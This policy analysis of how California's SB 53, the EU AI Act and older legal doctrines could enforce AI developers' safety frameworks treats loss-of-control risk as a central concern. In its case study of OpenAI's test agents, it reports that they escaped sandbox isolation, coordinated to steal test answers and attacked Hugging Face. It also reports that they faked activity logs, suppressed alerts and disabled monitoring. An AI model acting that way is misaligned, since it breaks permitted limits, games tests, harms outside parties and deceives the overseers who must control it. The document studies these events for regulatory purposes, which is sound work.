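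Requiring companies to publish statements did less. From 2016 the United Kingdom made large businesses publish their tax strategies, hoping that public scrutiny would discourage avoidance. *Qualitative Disclosure as a Tax Enforcement Mechanism* (Xia, 2024) found mostly no significant effect. Publishing figures may work better than publishing strategies, at least for some companies. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) studied how large European companies prepared for an upcoming requirement to publish their taxes by country. It found no overall effect, but tax rates paid by energy, utility and real estate companies rose by five to eight percentage points after 2021. Companies that cared about their reputation accounted for most of the increase.

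A published safety framework resembles the British tax strategies more than private reporting, because the company writes it and outsiders can't check much of it. The tax evidence suggests a regulator would learn more from confidential test logs and incident records than from the framework. Internal documents were also decisive in the ruling against Apple in the App Store case.

The burden of proof seems to matter too. Cowx and Kerr found that GAARs reduced avoidance most where the taxpayer bears the burden. In the earlier draft, a GAAR had almost no effect where the tax authority bore the whole burden, and a shared burden worked at least as well as putting it all on the taxpayer. Countries that place the burden on taxpayers may also differ in other ways that affect avoidance, such as how often they audit companies. In Britain, HMRC bears the burden, yet nearly all of the panel's published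 opinions have favoured it, although HMRC chooses which cases to send.

An enforcer with good records can manage even when it bears the burden of proof. Prosecutors in the Nate case must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, but they could find out how many orders the software had completed. Who bears the burden matters more when only the developer could have measured the fact in question, such as the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

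The size of penalties is harder to assess, because few studies compare them with what companies gained. The Illumina case suggests that companies do weigh penalties against gains, and a daily fine gives the buyer in a billion-dollar deal little reason to wait. Judging by the IRS's experience, companies probably care less about the penalty in the statute than about what they still owe after an appeal.

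Political support has been the least reliable condition. Audits of abusive tax schemes by the IRS's large-business division trended downward from 2008 to 2017 as the agency's resources declined, according to GAO's *Tax-Law Enforcement* (2019). This happened even though the doctrine became stronger in law during those years. At the SEC, a new chair was enough to end the Coinbase case and the rest of the SolarWinds case.

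Securities law partly remedies this by letting investors sue on their own. SolarWinds's shareholders settled their lawsuit for $26 million in 2022, three years before the SEC dropped its own case. SB 53 has no equivalent. If California's attorney general lost interest in the law, or feared that enforcing it would drive companies out of the state, nobody else could collect its penalties.

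## Two cases judged step by step: OpenAI's missing risk tiers and California's lawsuit

An assessor would need nearly every step of the work to judge two disputes over OpenAI from the autumn of 2026. In September, the Midas Project accused the company of releasing models without the risk ratings described in its legally binding framework. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's test agents had carried out. By early December, no court had ruled on either accusation.

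### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The framework describes risk tiers from 1 to 3, but none of the system cards for these three releases mentions a tier.

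OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and said that the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether staff ever assigned the tiers.

Unlike in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it is clear which document binds OpenAI, but that document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is worded more loosely than the accusation implies. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but it does not expressly promise to publish the tier itself.

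Other passages favor the Midas Project. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, which makes it harder to argue that such an assessment was impracticable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results of those assessments. If OpenAI assigned tiers, it should explain why it left them out of the summary. If it didn't, it seems to have skipped a step in its own procedure.

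The framework covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, so calling the June release a preview does not exempt it. But treating separate steps as one could help OpenAI. If the preview and the full GPT-5.6 were essentially the same model, a court might count one violation where the Midas Project counts two.

### Which omissions would be mere form

The framework names four categories of risk, and the missing tier matters much more in some than in others.

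| Risk category | Tiers in the binding framework | Comparable work by OpenAI | What the omission amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, in nearly the same words as Tier 3 | Form, since a reader can work out the tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | The Preparedness Framework has similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | Mostly form, if OpenAI tested each model against those thresholds |
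| Harmful manipulation | None | Prefers monitoring after release | No tier to assign, but OpenAI should be able to show the monitoring |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls largely exploratory | Many tests of alignment and monitoring, but no overall rating | Possibly a failure of substance |

The Midas Project puts most weight on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. The framework does track whether models can speed up AI research, but that is only part of the problem.

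OpenAI nevertheless collected a lot of relevant evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on alignment and on monitorability, meaning how easily people can detect misbehavior by watching a model and reading its reasoning. OpenAI tested whether Astra obeyed restrictions, deceived users, exchanged messages with other agents without permission or evaded monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also evaluated Astra.

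These tests measure much of what the tiers describe. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it performs like a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. It reaches Tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card reported a substantial decline in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI thought this decline put Astra in Tier 2 or Tier 3, or why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

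The framework requires OpenAI to write down that justification, and an assessor should ask for it first. If the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews safeguards, compared the results with a clear standard before the release and explained its decision, only the tier's label would be missing. The omission would be substantive if staff ran the tests but nobody decided what the results meant for loss of control, because that decision is the point at which the risk could have stopped the release.

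### Would a tier have changed the release?

Even a Tier 3 rating would not have triggered any particular safeguard. Forlini writes that each tier comes with different mitigations, but the framework lists none and contains only a promise of "appropriate" ones. The rating would mainly have made OpenAI explain publicly why it was releasing a model its monitors might not be able to catch.

The voluntary framework seems to have had more effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the model's system card, said that the Critical rating required stronger safeguards. The company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin. That is a real burden, but OpenAI had good reason to improve its monitoring after the July attack regardless of its framework.

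OpenAI has also acted on loss-of-control concerns without publishing a tier. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". The delay suggests that OpenAI takes the risk seriously, but it came two weeks after the Midas Project's accusation and gives little evidence of how OpenAI approved the three earlier releases.

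A false statement could be more serious than a missing rating. OpenAI writes of its cyber tiers, "We use these measurable thresholds for decision-making". If release records showed that nobody had used them, the statement might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance, unless OpenAI had made it reasonably and in good faith. Drafts of the system cards and the advisory group's recommendations would show whether OpenAI had used the tiers at all.

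Any penalty would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $9 million if each of the three categories with tiers counted separately. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing the ratings or by openly amending its own framework.

On the public evidence, OpenAI probably didn't meet its framework's requirements on loss of control. It should correct the cyber omission but shouldn't be fined for it. A penalty for the loss-of-control omission would be fair only if OpenAI can't show that it made an equivalent decision before the releases.

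### The attack on Hugging Face

California's lawsuit concerns harm outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full capabilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

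The agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or applications. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

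### Why SB 53 was reported not to cover it

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, but California officials concluded that SB 53 had not required it to report anything. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and this one did not.

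The officials' conclusion is more debatable under the law's category for models that deceive their developer. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably doubt that access to five datasets did so. An assessor who read the law for its purpose might answer that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together is the kind of warning sign the state wants reported.

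Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the reporting duty. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. It lists another that exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public disclosure rules, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. A court that required a report for every harmless escape would undo the legislature's choice.

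Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, though he has an interest in defending it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The audits might not have caught the problem in time, but they would have given outsiders access that did not depend on OpenAI's permission.

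The reporting duty is only one part of SB 53. Snow's statement did not settle whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In it, the company writes that its environments "are continuously monitored" and that models run in a sandbox, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. The July attack looks like such a case, but the phrase leaves OpenAI a lot of room to argue that it was not.

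### The legal grounds of California's case

In August, state attorneys general had raised other possible claims, telling OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company and its controlling nonprofit foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

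California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The title page cites both but not SB 53.

Neither law depends on the wording of a safety framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can find a practice fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive, so a developer that kept every written promise could still lose. This makes paper compliance a weaker defense than under SB 53, but companies also get less warning of what the law requires. OpenAI can fairly ask which rule specified how secure a test environment had to be.

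The nuisance claim has a different weakness. Bonta wants an order to end a danger, but the attack on Hugging Face is over, so the state needs to show that the danger continues. It alleges that OpenAI's agents have carried out similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information.

### Public assurances and private practice

California's central factual claim is that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for facts they expect to prove but don't know firsthand.

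| What California alleges | What else is publicly known | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed warnings for weeks | OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local | Staff messages showing who knew that agents had reached the internet, and when |
| OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring were misleading | Hugging Face, not OpenAI's monitoring, revealed the attack | The exact statements and their dates, next to the monitoring logs for the same weeks |
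| OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had disclosed only 27 publicly | OpenAI has published reports on some incidents | The full list, with the definition of "loss of control" and the harm in each case |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively | The subpoenas and OpenAI's complete replies |

The figure of 80 needs the most care. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the Guardian's report of it does not explain what the incidents were. If most involved agents reaching a harmless website from a test computer, 80 may be unremarkable for a company that tests on a huge scale. If the undisclosed incidents included attacks on outsiders, the gap between 80 and 27 would be strong evidence that OpenAI misled the public.

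To measure a dangerous ability, a developer may have to remove a model's refusals, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can hack. Reducing the safeguards for a test was therefore not necessarily reckless. But the test's safety then depends on containment and monitoring, so an assessor should ask whether OpenAI strengthened them when it weakened the models' own safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI did not do enough.

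OpenAI's decisions before the attack also look different when an assessor considers them together. Staff might reasonably have treated one strange connection in May as a technical fault. After the suspicious activity in late June and the server crash in early July, resuming the tests without stronger isolation was much harder to justify. How much harder depends on whether the same people saw all three signs. California's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both knowingly ignoring a warning and failing to notice it, though the first is far worse.

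The independent investigation produced good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the attack in August, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failures.

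The lawsuit could produce better evidence because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. It might also show how much power the foundation's safety committee had over internal tests.

### OpenAI's response

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. Two days after the suit, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, monitors them and discloses incidents.

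These steps matter to the order California wants, because a court has less reason to impose safeguards that already work. They don't answer the claim about what OpenAI told the public before July. The fact that rivals had similar problems doesn't answer it either, though it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

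OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind, but a stronger law might also suit it because it can afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals can. Whatever its reasons for supporting the law, an assessor should give OpenAI credit for what it changes in its own tests.

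### What California could win

Bonta asks the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay improperly obtained money, and surrender any profits from the violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

That last amount could vary greatly with how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million users who read a misleading assurance, the defendants would owe $5 billion. In either case, the court order may matter more than the penalty, since it could require changes that OpenAI would otherwise avoid. A useful order would specify results that a judge could check, such as how quickly the company must notice an agent that leaves its test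 environment.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

European officials are looking at the same attack and at similar incidents at Anthropic. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October after deciding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

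*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission has confirmed only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been found to have broken the AI Act.

The companies' best legal argument may be that the act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disagree. "Testing" accurately describes what both companies were doing. Lawmakers also had a sensible reason for the exemption, since developers might look less hard for dangerous abilities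 if every test risked a large fine.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A model can cause harm before anyone sells it, and a research exemption makes most sense when the research stays in the laboratory. On that reading, OpenAI and Anthropic could test whatever they liked but would be responsible for what reached the outside world.

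The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply because the act excludes testing in real-world conditions from it. Agents that break into another company's systems are acting in the real world. But "testing in real-world conditions" normally means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and neither company meant to run one. Applying the phrase to an accident would be difficult when the fine could be 3 percent of turnover.

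A stronger argument may be available if a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe. Its duties for that model would already have begun, so it could not easily call the work research before market entry. Training records and version histories would help show how closely the tested models were related to those on sale.

The companies could also argue that the Commission may punish only conduct after August 2, when it gained its power to fine. The underlying duties had applied for a year by then, but both companies had disclosed their incidents in July. The Commission would have a safer case if it found that their containment or risk assessments were still inadequate after August 2.

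The Commission has also asked whether the incidents affected organizations in the EU. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. If confirmed, this would give the Commission a more direct European connection.

The two companies may deserve different findings. OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them, while a configuration error had connected Anthropic's to the internet. For OpenAI, the Commission would need to examine how strong the isolation was and why the company was slow to notice the breach. For Anthropic, it should ask who checked the connection before the tests began and why the company did not notice the unauthorized access sooner.

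## Where AI safety differs from tax, securities and antitrust

People who propose rules for AI often borrow them from another field, such as aviation or nuclear power. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, warned against this habit in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025). He worried more that such analogies "constrain our imaginations" than that they mislead people. Comparing safety frameworks with tax schemes carries both risks, because substance-over-form doctrines depend on conditions that AI safety may lack.

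### Rules written by the company being judged

In *Gregory*, the Supreme Court could ask what Congress had meant by a reorganization. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, so an assessor who asks about the framework's purpose is asking what the company being assessed intended. OpenAI benefited from this in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, when it defended the release by explaining what it had meant to write in its framework.

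SB 53 may supply a purpose of its own. The text reproduced by AGORA defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no means of mitigating any risk would arguably not be a framework, just as Gregory's transfer to a company with no business was not a reorganization.

This argument works only in extreme cases. The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", and the California Assembly analysis calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". A developer that honestly published a weak framework and followed it would have given the public most of what the legislature asked for. The act therefore gives an assessor good grounds to act against a developer that misled readers, but much weaker grounds to require safeguards the developer never promised.

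Courts sometimes enforce purposes that private parties wrote. A charity's founders choose its mission, and a state attorney general can sue if the charity spends its money on something else. If the charity later changes its mission, it generally can't use earlier gifts for the new one. SB 53 gives the public no such protection, since a developer can replace its framework whenever it likes. That freedom is a bigger obstacle to enforcing the framework's purpose than the fact that the developer wrote it.

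Another solution is to have someone other than the developer write the rules. Gallagher points to American accounting, where companies follow standards set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit that the SEC oversees. If a similar body for AI published its reasons for each rule, assessors would not have to rely on the developer's account of the rule's purpose. SB 53 already requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, which could include standards from such a body.

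Having independent bodies write AI safety frameworks would not end paper compliance. The 3 percent rule that Enron exploited came from accounting standard-setters. But they replaced it in January 2003, about a year after Enron's bankruptcy. An AI company that benefits from a gap in its own framework has little reason to close it.

### No agreed unit of safety

A tax court can compare two sums of money. Knetsch lost money before tax, so his deal clearly made no sense without the tax saving. Safety has no such common unit. SB 53 measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, but it sets no probability threshold and requires only that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable and material".

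Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another puts the chance at 1 in 100,000. A safeguard that halved the risk would save an average of one life every two years on the first estimate, and one every 200 years on the second. No record of similar accidents exists to show who is right.

An AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A taxpayer usually knows what a scheme is worth, so the tax authority's main problem is getting the facts. An AI assessor could obtain every document a company has and still not know how dangerous its model is.

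An assessor can do much of the inquiry without a unit for measuring safety. The assessor can measure a delay in days and a safeguard's cost in dollars, and can find out what happened when a safety committee objected. Antitrust courts similarly decide who controls a company without putting a number on control. The lack of a unit matters most when the assessor asks whether a safeguard protected anyone, because an expensive safeguard may not work.

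*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have government examiners check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Private verifiers might eventually take over some of the first task, but never the second, which ARI considers a matter of public policy. The substance-over-form doctrines are much more useful for judging whether a developer follows its framework.

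Even when a developer sets a numerical limit, the number may not measure what people care about. According to Gallagher, after Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's 50 percent limit on the MASK honesty benchmark, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. xAI may have made the model more honest to meet the limit, in which case the limit was a real constraint, or it may only have trained the model to do better on that benchmark. An honesty test that xAI had never seen would help show which happened.

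### Judgment before or after the harm

Delay usually does little harm in tax enforcement. If a company wrongly avoids $10 million in tax and pays it three years later with 7 percent annual interest, the government receives about $12.3 million. But a later payment cannot undo some AI safety failures, such as deaths from a weapon built with a model's help or the theft of model weights.

In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California is asking a court to judge the attack after the fact. The attorney general argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A court order could prevent further attacks, but it would come too late to prevent this one.

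Merger law once had a similar problem. Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, American agencies often sued after companies had combined, and separating them could take years. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company in 1957, and the government needed 17 years to undo the deal. Companies must now usually wait 30 days before completing a large merger. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they need a court order to block the deal.

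A comparable AI law would make developers submit their test results and wait before releasing a model. Officials could examine every release closely, since frontier developers release far fewer models than the roughly 2,000 mergers companies report in a typical year. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer may publish its risk summary on the day of release, and nobody has to approve it. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

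Support for earlier judgment is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases, but on "unspecified criteria". Such review may stop a dangerous model, but developers can't plan for it and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

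Review before release also has drawbacks. A month's delay is long in this industry and can keep a useful model from people who need it, including those who defend computer networks. Such a review would also leave out internal tests. Merger officials know roughly what to look for, such as higher prices, while AI officials would have to judge risks that nobody can yet measure well.

ARI suggests a narrower power for emergencies. Senior federal officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These requirements would limit abuse, but the evidence might exist only inside the company.

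Regulators could decide when to judge compliance based on how hard a mistake would be to undo. A regulator can deal with a missing risk rating months later, since the developer can still publish it. But nobody can take back a powerful model's weights once they are public, so the case for review beforehand is strongest there.

### The incentive to promise less

If developers are penalized for breaking promises, they may promise less or write more vaguely. The most detailed evidence is in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was for AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate. The company dropped that figure while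 announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu's figures don't clearly show that the problem grew after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as it should have if legal force had caused the weakening.

| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of revisions | 6 | 6 |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |
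| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Share of all material changes that the developer's own account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row leaves out xAI, which published no account of its changes. Meta added 57 of the 121 new commitments in 2026. Without Meta, the increase in new commitments is small, but the figures still show no general retreat. Twelve revisions are too few to establish what the law caused, as Zhu acknowledges. Developers also knew in 2025 that the law was coming, so some may have weakened their frameworks early.

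A more serious limitation is that Zhu mostly compared the older, voluntary documents, while Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for regulators. A company that adds a thinner binding document has no need to weaken the voluntary one. According to its changelog, Anthropic's binding framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company withdrew the first three, so outsiders can't check how its legal promises changed.

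The count can also exaggerate the weakening. In version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into the binding document. Zhu groups such moves with weakenings, although this one may have given the commitments legal force. But excluding all such moves leaves the overall share at 75 percent. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's own policy, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Lily Stelling and colleagues also caution in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a revision may change what a company tells the public without changing what its staff do.

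Minimum content rules like those ARI proposes would prevent a developer from satisfying the law by promising only "appropriate" measures. Every framework would have to cover five kinds of risk and state its thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results. New standards could not give the public less protection than the previous ones.

ARI would let the government raise this floor when a developer demonstrates stronger safeguards, which might lead a leading developer to hold back its safety methods. Soviet factory managers learned to hold back output because planners raised the targets of factories that exceeded them. But a leading developer might also welcome a higher floor that its rivals would struggle to meet.

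Zhu proposes a less burdensome remedy: requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. In their current accounts of changes, developers fail to clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. With a list, regulators and customers would notice sooner when a company weakened its framework, though the company could still weaken it.

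### Whether the state can keep up

Investigating a developer's claims takes staff, and the enforcing bodies have few AI specialists. The European unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its powers took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A New York Times report from late September put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and said that budget and staffing limits had hampered enforcement (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to a Czech report (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

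The small team sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 1,914 positions there, but about three-quarters are in grants and disaster funding, emergency management and public safety communications, so the total is a poor measure of the state's ability to assess a frontier model. New York's oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September.

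California also lacks a routine way to check what developers tell it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Regulators must compete with developers for the few people who could check developers' claims more thoroughly. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while Ball went to OpenAI and Cuéllar to Anthropic.

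The shortage of technical experts matters less when an investigator is finding out whether a committee met, or whether staff wrote a risk memo after the launch, because neither question requires a background in machine learning. A small team can also concentrate on a handful of companies, while the IRS has to choose among thousands of large businesses. But it takes an expert to judge whether a test could have revealed a dangerous ability, and a regulator without one may have to accept the developer's word.

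California is trying to build up outside expertise. Moses describes two new laws there. SB 813 creates government-credentialed verifiers, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to recommend by November 16 whether independent verification should become mandatory. Ball raises the possibility that regulators will use advanced AI themselves. It could help a small office search millions of log entries, though the office would need to be careful about relying on a model made by the company it was investigating.

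### The case for flexible disclosure

Some experts think the law should not prescribe safeguards at all. According to Gallagher, Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. In his 2025 paper, Ball cites thresholds based on computing power as an example. Many were set before reasoning models appeared, which gain much of their ability in later training, and would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier.

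Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A disclosure law lets governments learn while the technology develops. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar case for starting with structured transparency. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law.

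Ball, however, would go beyond disclosure and have governments authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from certain lawsuits when customers misused their models. The certifiers might compete by being lenient, though Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. He would also regulate the whole company instead of individual models, which would make it harder for a developer to escape a rule by calling a new model a mode or an update.

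The speed of AI development is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against judging a developer's conduct by its purpose, because that judgment can take account of methods that didn't exist when lawmakers wrote the rule. Disclosure produces useful evidence only if it is reasonably complete, and SB 53, as state officials read it, did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers could let developers choose their safeguards and still require them to keep dated records, list changes to their frameworks and report serious escapes from testing. Those duties would not go out of date as new kinds of models appear.
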